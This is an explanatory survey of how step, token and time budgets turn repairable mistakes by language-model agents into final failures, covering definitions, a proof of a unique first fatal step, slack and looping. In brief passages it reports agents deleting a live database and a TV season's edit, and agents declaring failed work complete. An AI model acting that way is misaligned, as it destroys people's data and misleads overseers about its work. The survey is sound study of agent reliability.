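# Budget-bounded recoverability for language-model agents

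## How can a budget make a repairable mistake final?

A language-model agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Agents repair software, fill in web forms and steer robots, sometimes for hours without supervision. Each run has a budget, which caps the actions, text, money or time it may use. Budget-bounded recoverability is the ability to repair a mistake and still finish the task with what remains of that budget. Many mistakes are easy to undo, for example by restoring a file's old contents. But the mistake and the repair both use up part of the budget, and the agent still has to do the original task afterwards.

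### What happens in a run

The model only reads and writes text. A second program, the harness, runs the model's actions, keeps its history and enforces its limits. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes the cycle for agents that operate a web browser, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness assembles the history and passes it to the model. The model writes a response, which may include reasoning, a plan and notes as well as an action. The harness extracts the action, executes it and adds the result to the history for the next round. Each round is called a step, and the full record of a run's steps is its trajectory.

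Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that prints the wrong date on invoices, and the harness stops every run after 50 steps. At step 4 the agent opens a file that handles dates, but the file is a leftover copy, nearly identical to the one the program uses. The agent rewrites it and runs the tests, which still fail. It assumes its edit was wrong and tries several variants. At step 41 it searches for the place where the program loads its date code and finds that nothing reads the file it has been editing.

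The repair is routine: the agent has to restore the leftover copy, open the right file, make the edit there, run the tests, and fix any problems they reveal. Suppose this takes twelve steps. The agent has only nine left, so it can't finish the repair. If it had run the same search at step 20, it would have had thirty steps left, and the mistake would only have delayed it.

Researchers often use "agent" to mean a model together with its harness, the software around it, and with reason. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran older benchmarks through one shared harness and compared the scores with the published ones. On a set of database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. The trajectories suggest that most of the gain came from the harness misreading fewer of the model's actions. How much an agent can do in a given number of steps therefore depends partly on its harness.

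### Why every run has a cap

An agent does not reliably stop when it is getting nowhere. *Setting Limits*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software Inspect, recommends caps because a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing, and a command it starts can hang indefinitely, both of which cost money. On a set of lateral-thinking puzzles, Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash read an average of about 1.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task and scored 32%, while GPT-5-mini read about 45,000 and scored 27%. Some of the Gemini runs had fallen into loops, going back over old reasoning and trying reworded versions of actions that had already failed.

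Budgets come in five kinds. A step budget limits the number of rounds. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on copies of everyday web applications, allows 50 browser actions per task. A token budget limits the total text that the model reads and writes over the run. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at one time, so a long history has to be shortened to fit. The harness that Ishmam and Marino use shows the model only the latest web page in full, because the description of a single page can run to thousands of tokens. A money budget limits spending. In *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that work out what compiled programs do, the budget starts at three dollars per challenge. A time budget limits how long the run can last. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robot puzzles in simulation, gives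 most of its agents 190 minutes per puzzle.

Most harnesses enforce several of these limits at once. In *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026), each run has 3,600 seconds, one million tokens and 200 messages, and the agent's instructions state these limits. At the deadline, the harness cancels the run and grades whatever answer is there. Once the tokens are used up, it blocks the next call to the model. Inspect also scores the runs it cuts off, and UK AISI notes that the score is nearly always "incorrect".

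People chose these limits, such as 50 steps or 190 minutes, to keep an evaluation affordable or to match what a customer would tolerate, not because the task required them. A different limit can change the outcome of the invoice agent's mistake at step 4, even though the files and the bug are the same.

### Two ways to lose a task

If an agent deletes a company's only copy of its customer database, no number of further steps will bring the records back. By contrast, the invoice agent at step 41 has identified the repair and can take every action in it, but its remaining budget is too small to complete them.

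The difference is harder to see in practice. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder's first exchanges with Railway, the company's cloud provider, indicated that neither the database nor any backup was recoverable. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that the provider keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the agent's delete command had made the customer's backups look unavailable. The deletion was reversible, but the provider had to reverse it. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on what copies exist and who can reach them.

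In another case, the budget that ran short was apparently time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped the finished edit of a season, which had taken months to make. If the raw footage survives, editors can cut the season again, but not in a few weeks, so the show can't air on schedule. A year before the release date, the same deletion would have been expensive but repairable.

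Experimenters can separate irreversible mistakes from other causes of failure by letting the agent reset the scene. In the stricter of the two settings that Wang and colleagues use, a robot gets one attempt and the scene never resets, so a part that falls out of reach stays there. They reran the agent GPT-6 Astra, with and without resets, on 15 puzzles it had failed in this setting but solved in an easier one. Resets alone raised its success rate from 24% to about 42%. More than half of the runs with resets still failed, even though no mistake in the scene was permanent. Giving the agent the exact positions and shapes of the parts helped much more than resets did, so much of what it lacked was information. Resets help only if the agent has the time and knowledge to do better on the next try.

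### States, actions and goals

The standard model for such problems in planning research is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition rule and a reward. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For the invoice agent, it includes the contents of every file and the programs that are running. The transition rule gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action in a given state, or the probability of each possible next state if the outcome is uncertain. In the simplest case, the reward is one for reaching a goal state (the tests pass, the order is in the system) and zero otherwise.

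"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. Two runs that arrive at the same files are therefore in the same position, even if one made more mistakes along the way. This lets us ask whether the goal is still reachable from a state without considering how the run got there. A state from which no course of action reaches the goal is a dead end.

Agents seldom see the whole state. A web agent sees only the current page, and a coding agent sees only the files it has opened. A decision problem with this limit is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The limit explains why the agent in the invoice case discovered its mistake late. The edit was in the wrong file from the start, but nothing the agent read before step 41 showed this, and it kept using steps at the usual rate.

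Wang and colleagues define success in their robot puzzles so that a run can fail by entering a failure state or by running out of time. Each puzzle has goal states, such as a ring free of its post, and may have failure states, such as a dropped part. A run succeeds if it reaches a goal state within the step limit without passing through a failure state. More time can't help once a part has dropped, but a robot that reaches the limit with the ring half off the post has entered no failure state and might have succeeded with more time.

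A cap thus changes what counts as a dead end. The files alone no longer tell anyone whether the invoice program can still get its fix, because the same files with thirty steps left are a different situation from those files with nine. Ishmam and Marino make this point about web agents, and it is the central idea of the whole subject: **whether an error is recoverable depends on the state and on the remaining budget together.**

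With a finite budget, an agent can lose a run without taking any single bad action. Rereading pages and going in circles does no damage, and the task remains as solvable in principle as it was at the start. But at some step, the shortest way to finish no longer fits within the remaining budget. Without a finite budget, the agent could wander indefinitely and its failure need never become irreversible.

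### How often runs end at a cap

Caps end a large share of failed runs in some settings and few in others. Kerboua and colleagues ran eight models in a simple harness on their web tasks, and 878 of the 1,683 failed runs (52%) had reached the 50-step limit. They also tested five coding agents, which have richer tools, on the same tasks, and only 92 of 633 failed runs (14.5%) reached the limit. The share ranged from 3.5% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 to 32% for OpenCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

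The time limit matters more on the robot puzzles. Wang and colleagues examined 2,214 failed runs and found that 40% had used up their budget. In another 28.5%, the agent gave up and cited lack of time, in one case with about 28 minutes left, so a limit can end a run before the harness enforces it.

In long software projects, by contrast, a mistake can become final because the agent never notices it, even when budget remains. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where agents keep extending their own code through a series of assignments, only 12% of the failed assignments ran to within five minutes of the time budget. More often, the agent stopped early and reported success. In 52% of the failures, it declared the work complete and named no problem.

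Even when a run ends at the cap, the cap may not have caused the failure. Kerboua and colleagues describe two runs that reached a cap of 50 actions. In one, an agent asked to write up a support ticket as a page in a notes application spent every action in the ticketing system and never opened the notes application. In the other, an agent gathered the details of an order from two programs and filled in the sales form in a third, but ran out of steps with the screen still reading "Not Saved". A few more steps might well have let the second agent finish, but nothing suggests they would have helped the first.

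*DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, similarly sorts its budget-exhausted runs by whether the agent never found the information it needed, failed to complete the operation on the target device, or failed to recover from an explicit error. For Claude Opus 4.8, 60% of these runs belong to the first group. Counts of runs that hit a limit therefore give only a rough upper bound on how often a limit made a repairable mistake final, and they leave out runs that agents ended early because they expected to run out of time.

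*Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, an abstract by Kadu and Krishnan for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes agents that stall on solvable tasks. Such an agent commits early to a wrong approach, learns little from the environment's feedback, and repeats minor variations until the step budget runs out. Kadu and Krishnan's method scores progress during the run and, after five low scores in a row, makes the agent stop and diagnose the cause. On 134 household tasks in a text-only simulation, this raised the success rate of the small model Qwen-3-8B from 35% to 75%, and that of GPT-5 from 46% to 88%. Since the method works within the same run, many of the stalled runs must have had a way to reach the goal while steps remained. The diagnosis requires extra model calls, so an agent that saves steps this way may use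 more tokens.

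## How is recoverability within a budget defined?

Many of the stalled runs that Kadu and Krishnan rescued must still have had a way to the goal. To tell such runs from lost ones, we need an exact definition of when a way exists. Ishmam and Marino give one in an appendix to their work on web agents. They train small models on corrected versions of the models' own failures. A stronger model, the teacher, reads a failed run, locates the step where it went wrong, and rewrites the agent's responses from that step on. The method depends on locating a point of failure, so they define that point and prove that every failed run has one.

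### The definition

Let T be the step budget, and suppose the agent has taken t actions, so that T − t steps remain. Ishmam and Marino attach a flag to this moment, written νₜ (the Greek letter nu), which is either 1 or 0:

> νₜ = 1 if some sequence of at most T − t actions, starting from the state after the first t actions of the run, ends in success. Otherwise νₜ = 0.

The run is recoverable after t actions if the flag is 1. The state includes everything the agent can't see. The sequence can be any list of actions that the harness accepts, including one nobody has thought of. The agent's notes and reasoning don't affect the flag, because they influence which action the agent picks next but not which actions would work.

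Submitting the answer is also an action. In Ishmam and Marino's setup, a run ends when the agent sends its answer to the user or has used its 30 steps. A judge model marks the run as a success or a failure only after it ends, so any repair has to leave a step for the submission.

In the invoice example, T is 50, and we assume that finishing takes at least twelve steps. After 38 actions the agent has exactly twelve steps left, and the flag is 1. After 39 it has eleven, and the flag is 0, even if the edit it tried at step 39 did no more damage than the one before. At step 41 the agent runs the search that reveals its mistake, but it needed to run it by step 38 to finish within the budget.

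### Why a failed run has exactly one first fatal step

The first fatal step is the earliest step after which the flag is 0. Ishmam and Marino prove that every failed run has exactly one, given four assumptions:

1. The budget is finite, and an agent that submits early can't change the result afterwards.
2. Outcomes are certain: the same actions from the same starting state always lead to the same state.
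3. The run earns a single reward, 1 or 0, when it ends.
4. The task is solvable within the budget from its initial state, so ν₀ = 1.

The main part of the proof shows that the flag can fall but never rise. If it rose from 0 after t actions to 1 after t + 1, some sequence of at most T − t − 1 actions would succeed from the later state. Adding the agent's action at step t + 1 to the front of that sequence gives a sequence of at most T − t actions. Because outcomes are certain, this longer sequence succeeds from the earlier state. The agent had T − t actions left at that point, so the flag was already 1, which is a contradiction. An agent therefore can't gain a possibility by acting, because it could already reach any later outcome by way of the action it took.

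By the fourth assumption, the flag starts at 1. At the end of a failed run it is 0, because the agent either ran out of steps without succeeding or submitted early and fixed the result at 0. Since the flag never goes from 0 back to 1, it must change exactly once during a failed run.

The proof also shows that the agent had a better option at the fatal step. The flag was still 1 just before that step, so some sequence of actions would have succeeded. Taking the first action in that sequence would have kept the flag at 1, since the rest would fit in the remaining steps. The agent took a different action, which may have done no damage beyond using up a step and leaving too few for the shortest completion.

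Ishmam and Marino also formalized the result for finite versions of the setting in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### What the proof needs from its assumptions

Without a budget, the proposition is false because an agent can fail without ever taking a fatal step. For example, an agent that clicks back and forth between two pages of a shop forever never succeeds, but it could still place the order after any click, so the flag stays at 1. An agent without a budget can still reach a fatal step by destroying something it needs.

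The fourth assumption excludes tasks that nobody could finish within the budget. For those tasks, the formula returns step 1 as the first fatal step, even though no other first action would have helped. Ishmam and Marino leave it to benchmark designers to ensure solvability, and one successful demonstration per task is enough to establish it.

The reward must be all or nothing so that "success" has one meaning. If a task gives partial credit, the same argument applies to each score separately. For example, an agent might lose its last chance of full marks at step 12 and its last chance of half marks at step 26.

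### When outcomes are random

Outcomes are certain in a benchmark whose websites run in sealed containers that researchers can reset and replay, but on the live web, pages can time out and items can sell out. Ishmam and Marino note that when outcomes are uncertain, the flag becomes the highest probability of success that any way of acting could achieve from the current state with the remaining steps. Planning researchers call this the goal probability.

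Suppose an agent must download a file and then submit, the server answers half of all requests, and three steps remain. The agent has time for two download attempts, so its chance of finishing is 1 − ½ × ½ = 75%. If the first attempt fails, the agent has time for only one more, and its chance falls to 50%. If that attempt works, the chance rises to 100%, since only the submission is left.

The proof rules out any such rise when outcomes are deterministic, but only a rise on average when they are random. The 50% before the second attempt already included the chance that the server would answer. In a single run, however, a lucky outcome can restore an option that seemed lost.

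Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold for the chance of success, below which a run counts as lost. If the threshold is 60%, the download run is lost after the first attempt and recoverable again after the second. If it is 40%, the run is never lost. Researchers also have to decide whether a run is lost when its chance first falls below the threshold, or only if it stays there. Counting a run as lost only when its chance is exactly zero would avoid both choices, because such a run can't recover later. But few situations on the live web are that hopeless, and a run with a one-in-a-million chance would still count as recoverable.

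### Three readings of "a repair exists"

Ishmam and Marino's standard is generous. Suppose a user asks which printer in an online shop has the most reviews, and the judge checks only the agent's answer. The agent wastes 29 of its 30 steps and never opens the shop. It could still succeed by sending the name of the right printer, so the flag is 1. The first fatal step of such a run is therefore always its last, however the agent spent the others. Few people would call this agent's position recoverable, because it doesn't know which name to send.

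In the philosophy paper *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) asks whether Maisy can open a safe if she doesn't know the combination. Schwarz says that she can open it "effectively", because she is able to dial the right digits, but not "transparently", because she doesn't know which digits are right. Transparent ability roughly means that she can open the safe simply by deciding to open it. Ishmam and Marino's flag records only whether success is possible in the effective sense.

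A stricter reading counts only repairs that the agent could work out. Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, explain that a strategy for an agent with incomplete information must prescribe the same choice in all situations that the agent can't tell apart. They also separate three claims: that a working strategy exists, that the agent knows one exists, and that the agent knows which strategy works. Maisy may be sure that some combination opens the safe without knowing which one, so the second claim can be true of her while the third is false.

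The rule about identical choices doesn't by itself exclude lucky guesses. A fixed plan such as "Dial 448-961-5237" satisfies it, because the plan prescribes the same choice in every situation. On the stricter reading, a plan counts as a repair only if it succeeds in every situation that the agent can't tell apart from its own. The plan may include steps that gather information. With enough time, Maisy has such a plan, because she can try every combination in turn. A budget therefore limits what an agent can find out as well as what it can do.

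What the agent knows also depends on its harness. In Ishmam and Marino's harness, the agent keeps a fact from an earlier page only if it wrote the fact down. If an agent reads an order code, fails to note it and moves on, the shop stays in the same state and the flag doesn't change. On the stricter reading, though, the repair gets longer, because the agent has to go back and read the code again.

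On the third reading, recoverability depends on whether the particular agent would find a repair if we let it continue. This is close to an older account of ability by the philosopher G. E. Moore, which Schwarz also discusses. Moore held that people can do something if they would do it if they tried. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this account to coding agents. Because a language model may choose differently each time it runs, they use the probability that the same agent succeeds if it resumes from a given step with its history and the remaining budget. They place the point of no return at the earliest step from which this probability stays at 15% or less, allowing for sampling error.

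### How the readings can disagree about a date

A small example shows how far apart the three dates can be. An agent has 20 steps to repair a broken settings file. It has six backups, only one of which works, and it can test a backup only by restoring it. Restoring a backup takes one step, and so does submitting. The oldest backup is the one that works, but nothing the agent can see indicates this. The agent spends its first steps on unrelated files and learns nothing about the backups.

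| Reading | Shortest repair | Steps needed | First fatal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some sequence of actions works | Restore the oldest backup, submit | 2 | 19 |
| A policy with the agent's information is sure to succeed | Try up to six backups, submit | 7 | 14 |
| This agent would succeed | Try backups from the newest, read a log after each, submit | 13 | 8 |

After ten steps on unrelated files, the run is recoverable on the first two readings but not on the third. With two steps left, the agent is in Maisy's position because it knows that restoring one of the backups would work, but not which one.

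The second date also depends on how likely the policy must be to succeed. If each backup is equally likely to be correct, an agent with four steps left can test three of them before it submits, and succeeds half the time. If a 50% chance of success is enough, the second date therefore moves from step 14 to step 17.

The first reading always puts the first fatal step latest, because anything the agent would do is itself a sequence of actions. The other two can come in either order. If this agent had started with the oldest backup, it would have needed only three steps (restore, read the log, submit), and its first fatal step would have been 18. But it would have picked the working backup first only by luck, and a policy that has to succeed wherever that backup is can't assume it will be tried first.

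In the invoice example, the twelve-step repair included opening the right file and running the tests. An agent needs those steps because it doesn't know the correct edit yet. A sequence of actions that wrote the correct edit straight away would be shorter, so on the first reading the run would stay recoverable beyond step 38. The assumption that the repair takes at least twelve steps is reasonable only for an agent that still has to find the fix.

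The gap can be even wider in real runs. Shen and colleagues gave an agent 100 steps to fix each of a set of real bugs in open-source software. In one run, on the plotting library Matplotlib, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. When they resumed the agent from just before that step, it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts. When they resumed it from just after, it succeeded in none of 32, although 94 steps remained. An engineer who already had the correct patch could presumably have applied it in a few steps, even late in the run. So recoverability is lost at about step 6 under the third reading and close to step 100 under the first.

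On the third reading, dates depend on the agent and the budget, as Shen and colleagues emphasize. Replacing the model may change the date even if the files stay the same. The agent's chance of success also doesn't always fall steadily, and in two of the 47 failed runs they traced, it clearly rose again at some point. Part of a late fall can come from the shrinking budget rather than from anything the agent did. They checked this on ten runs by resuming the agent with all 100 steps instead of only the steps it had left. In six of the ten, the step with the largest loss moved by at most three steps, and where the results differed, the larger budget moved it later.

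They also need their own version of the fourth assumption. If an agent solves a task at most one time in eight, Shen and colleagues call the task doomed from the start and don't look for the step that caused the failure. Another agent may be able to solve the same task.

The appropriate reading depends on how the date will be used. A program that decides whether to restart a run needs the third, because the same agent will continue if the program doesn't intervene. The first makes more sense for Ishmam and Marino, whose teacher takes over from a weaker agent and may see a repair that the weaker agent would miss. The second suits anyone who wants to judge the agent's choices fairly. Schwarz makes the corresponding point that we wouldn't blame Maisy for leaving the safe shut, even if opening it would have prevented a tragedy.

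### The first fatal step and the root cause

An obvious objection to the definition is that the first fatal step often isn't where the run went wrong. Loops show this clearly, and they are common. In Ishmam and Marino's tests, about 97% of the runs of a small model without special training ended in a loop. Suppose an agent with 30 steps starts circling between two pages at step 6 and never stops, and the task would take eight more steps from either page. The flag is still 1 after 22 actions, when eight steps remain, so step 23 is the first fatal step. But the click at step 23 is the same as the click at step 21, so a developer who wants to improve the agent would learn little from it and should look at step 6 or whatever led up to it.

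Ishmam and Marino accept that the two can differ. The root cause a person would name, they write, might be a page the agent misread three steps earlier. Their definition concerns what could still be done, not what was to blame, and they gave the same instruction to the human annotators who marked their failed runs. To call a run "doomed in practice" is to predict how this agent will behave if nobody interferes. The looping run can still succeed if a supervisor steps in at step 15 or the harness forces a change of plan, but by step 23 it is too late for either.

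The reply is sound, but it limits what the first fatal step can tell us. The step sets a deadline for the most knowledgeable intervention, and a less knowledgeable one may have to come earlier. It also doesn't explain the failure. Ishmam and Marino prompt their own teacher model to find something closer to a root cause, the earliest step that set the run on the path to failure. This does little harm to their method, because a teacher that picks a step before the fatal one only rewrites a few more responses than necessary. Picking a later step is much worse, since the part of the run that the teacher keeps then contains the fatal step and no continuation can succeed.

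Most other researchers have started from the root cause, which they define by imagining a correction. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies teams of agents. It calls a mistake decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agents acted correctly from that step onward, and it takes the earliest such mistake as the cause. If the budget is the same, acting correctly from a given step onward can save a run exactly when the task was still solvable just before that step. This is true of every step up to and including the first fatal one. Among these steps, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest mistake, while Ishmam and Marino choose the last step. In the looping run, the earliest mistake could be step 6, and the first fatal step is step 23.

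The result differs if the agents have to continue without help. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) builds this third reading into its definition of a cause. Its test replaces one action with the ideal one and then lets the same agents continue. An agent put back on the right page may enter the same loop again, in which case the step doesn't qualify. Some failed runs may contain no qualifying step, because the agents would still have failed after any single correction. *ReCast* (2026) uses a similar test, with a feasible corrective action instead of the ideal one. It describes the root cause as unique by definition, since the definition takes the earliest step that passes. The first fatal step is also unique, but because the flag can fall only once.

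*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical failure as the first unrecoverable one and treats it as the root cause. In practice, its annotators mark the earliest failure from which the agent *does not* recover, which may be one it could have repaired. This rule does skip mistakes that the agents overcame. In one run, Zhang and colleagues had marked a failure that the agents overcame by switching from the web-browsing agent to the file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an agent made up a file path. Both marks are defensible because correct action from either failure onward would have saved the run.

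In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) label the decisive error in each failed run of a coding agent separately from the lock-in step, after which they saw no recovery. They stress that such a run is "only empirically unrecoverable", meaning that the agent didn't recover, even if it could have. In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a project folder managed by Git, a program for tracking changes to code. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message. By step 6 the agent had committed itself to working in the wrong folder, and they mark this as the lock-in. At step 23, with the site finished, Git reported that the folder wasn't one of its projects. Yet the agent could presumably have moved its pages into the right folder at step 7, or even at step 23. On Ishmam and Marino's definition, the run would become unrecoverable only once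 too few steps remained to make that fix.

A failed run may also lack a single root cause. In 30 of Shen and colleagues' 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for half or more of the loss. Such a run still has exactly one first fatal step if Ishmam and Marino's assumptions are met.

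## How does a costly mistake use up the room for repair?

Ishmam and Marino's flag drops from 1 to 0 at the first fatal step. Until then it is 1 whether the run has thirty steps to spare or none, so it doesn't show how close the run is to becoming unrecoverable. We can measure this with the run's slack, which is the number of steps the agent could still waste and finish anyway.

### Slack

The idea comes from real-time scheduling, the study of how computers finish jobs by their deadlines, where researchers also call it laxity. *Laxity dynamics and LLF schedulability analysis on multiprocessor platforms* (Lee, Easwaran and Shin) defines a job's laxity as the time left until its deadline minus the processing time it still needs. A job with ten seconds left and six seconds of work to do has a laxity of four seconds. Laxity stays the same while the job runs, because both numbers fall together,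 but it shrinks while the job waits, because only the time left falls. It never rises, and a job with negative laxity will miss its deadline.

An agent's slack is its remaining step budget minus the fewest steps that would finish the task from its current state, including repairs. A run is recoverable while its slack is zero or more, so the first fatal step is the one that takes slack below zero.

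*Exploiting Spot Instances for Time-Critical Cloud Workloads Using Optimal Randomized Strategies* (Bhuyan, Kodialam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice. The moment slack reaches zero is the paper's "point of no return". From then on the job can't wait, and if no cheap machine is free, it has to move to an expensive one that is always available. An agent with zero slack can also still finish, but only if it gets every remaining step right, and it seldom has an expensive alternative that is sure to work.

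A waiting job at least gets no longer. An agent can add to its own remaining work, and for that reason it can lose slack faster than one unit per step. Every step uses up one step of the budget, so the loss is one plus whatever the step adds to the completion cost:

- A perfect step lowers the completion cost by one, so slack doesn't change.
- A wasted step, such as rereading a page, leaves the completion cost as it was, so slack falls by one.
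- A wrong step that takes another step to undo raises the completion cost by one, so slack falls by two.

If nobody can undo the action and the task depends on what it destroyed, no amount of slack is enough. When outcomes are certain, no step can add slack. If one step seemed to bring the goal two steps closer, the earlier count of steps remaining wasn't the shortest. Repairs that work only some of the time have to be modeled with probabilities, as planning theory does.

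### A run with 20 steps

Suppose an agent has 20 steps for a task whose shortest solution takes 10. It starts with a slack of 10, and its first three steps are correct. At step 4 it starts down a wrong path, and each wrong step needs one step to undo. After j wrong steps, 17 − j steps remain. The agent needs 7 + j of them, seven for the rest of the task and j for undoing:

> slack = (17 − j) − (7 + j) = 10 − 2j

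| After step | Wrong steps so far | Steps remaining | Steps needed | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 11 | 13 | −2 |

The mistake began at step 4, but after step 8 the agent can still finish, using five steps to undo the mistake and seven to do the remaining work. The sixth wrong step, at step 9, makes it impossible to finish, even though the agent has used less than half of its budget and has eleven steps left.

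The date depends heavily on how the agent can undo its work. Many tools can restore a saved copy in one step, no matter how many changes came after it. The next table compares different kinds of undo and different budgets.

| Budget | How the agent undoes the wrong steps | Wrong steps it can afford | First fatal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One at a time | 5 | 9 |
| 20 | One step restores a copy saved at the start | 6 | 10 |
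| 20 | One step restores a copy saved after step 3 | 9 | 13 |
| 30 | One at a time | 10 | 14 |
| 30 | One step restores a copy saved after step 3 | 19 | 23 |

A recent saved copy helps almost as much here as a 50% larger budget. A copy from the start helps much less, because restoring it also erases the three good steps. A recent copy and a larger budget work best together. Ten extra steps of budget leave room for ten more wrong steps when the agent has a recent copy, but only five more when it has to undo its steps one at a time.

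We calculated all these figures from assumed step counts. They also use the shortest sequence that works, which includes no steps for finding out what went wrong. If that took two steps, the agent would have to stop after four wrong steps, and in the first case the fatal step would move from 9 to 8.

### The price of a mistake

A mistake uses up slack in four ways: the agent wastes work before it notices the mistake, diagnoses it, undoes it, and redoes any good work that the mistake or the repair destroyed. Doing the right thing for the first time doesn't use up slack, because the completion cost already included it.

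The invoice agent from the opening example had 47 steps left after step 3. Opening the right file, editing it, testing it and fixing what the tests revealed would have taken 11 of them, leaving a slack of 36. The agent instead spent 37 steps, from step 4 to step 40, on the leftover copy. Diagnosing the mistake took one more step, the search at step 41, and restoring the copy takes another. There was no good work to redo, so the mistake uses 39 steps in total, three more than the slack. The agent spent 37 of those steps before it noticed the mistake.

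Late detection often uses the most slack because the wasted work grows with every step before the agent notices the mistake, while the other parts of the loss may not. The invoice agent would need only one step to restore the file, whether it had made two failed edits or twenty. If each wrong step must be undone separately, a delay adds both wasted steps and steps to undo them. In the 20-step run, noticing after one wrong step uses two steps of slack, and noticing after five uses all ten.

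Some of the work done after a mistake can be kept, though, such as the web pages that an agent built in the wrong folder in the case from Zhao and colleagues. Steps between a mistake and its discovery reduce slack only if the repair has to discard what they produced.

### How many steps do repairs take in practice?

Zhao and colleagues labelled 1,794 runs of coding agents that used 2025 models such as GPT-5, and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. A successful recovery took a median of five steps, which would be half the slack in the 20-step example. Failed recoveries took a median of twelve, but a repair that isn't working tends to go on until the agent gives up or the run ends, so the difference doesn't show that long repairs cause failure.

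In the failed runs, the first visible sign of trouble came about ten steps after the decisive error, twice as long as a typical successful recovery took. This fits the claim that detection takes the most steps, but it compares failed runs with successful ones. The recovery times also don't separate diagnosis from undoing and redoing, so the four-part breakdown is still derived rather than measured.

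An agent can keep losing slack after evidence of its mistake appears, so earlier signs would not always have helped. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but 92% of agents in the successful runs responded to at least one signal, compared with 37% in the failed runs before lock-in.

An agent can also respond to the evidence but get the cause wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that in 24% of the failed runs, agents kept repairing the wrong problem after lock-in. These runs used 39% of all the steps taken after lock-in, typically 21 steps each. Those steps may not have prevented a success, since the runs already looked lost, but they show how long an agent can keep working from a wrong diagnosis.

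*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces such a case in a simulated airline's customer service. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only a customer's outbound flight to business class, although the airline's rules require the same class for every flight in a reservation. The booking system charged for two business-class flights, and the payment failed because the gift card didn't cover them. The agent concluded that the problem was the payment, so it tried another card, then a split payment, then a card that had already failed. At step 45, it handed the customer to a human. None of these attempts brought the task closer to completion, because no method of payment could have made the original plan valid.

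### Runs with no single bad step

Rereading a page does no damage, but it still uses up slack. If the agent in the 20-step example takes its three good steps and then reads the same page repeatedly, it can still finish after ten readings, but the eleventh, at step 14, leaves too few steps to complete the task.

Such repetition is common. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that agents made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), about a fifth of the actions of two web agents were repeats. Counting repeats misses part of the waste, because the agent that repeated itself slightly less took more steps overall, as it tended to drift into irrelevant actions.

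In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a step as looping if the agent repeats an earlier tool call and gets the same result, so that it learns nothing new. On a set of tool-use tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B took an average of 10.5 more actions in runs with loops than in runs without them, and an average looping run included 6.5 repeated actions. Across six models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others.

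Agents loop partly because they lose track of what they have done. When a history grows too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary, which raised the share of Qwen3-8B runs with loops from 29% to 57%. Chen and colleagues then took 300 shortened histories and removed the record of the latest action from a copy of each. The model repeated that action 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it. But agents also loop when they can see their full history, so better records would not eliminate the problem.

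### Do loops cause failures?

Looping runs fail more often, but an agent that doesn't know how to proceed may both loop and fail for that reason. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), which gave a language model a puzzle box to open, reports that loops often used up the model's allowance of actions and that success was lower where loops were more frequent (a correlation of −0.69). It doesn't establish whether the loops caused the failures. To test that, researchers have to remove the loops and keep the budget the same.

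*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of possible actions without writing out its reasoning. Each run had at most 100 actions. Whenever Jev was about to take the same action for a third time in what looked like the same situation, the harness substituted the action Jev ranked next. Success rose from 78% to 89% on household tasks, from 39% to 62% on navigation tasks and from 54% to 66% on cooking tasks. Jev had no extra steps and no help from a stronger model, so in many of the runs that failed without the substitution, the budget was large enough but repetition used it up.

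When a language model took over for two actions at each such point, success rose further, to an average of 99% on the household and navigation tasks and 84% on the cooking tasks, where some actions are irreversible. This larger gain came from both fewer wasted steps and better choices, so it can't all count as recovered slack.

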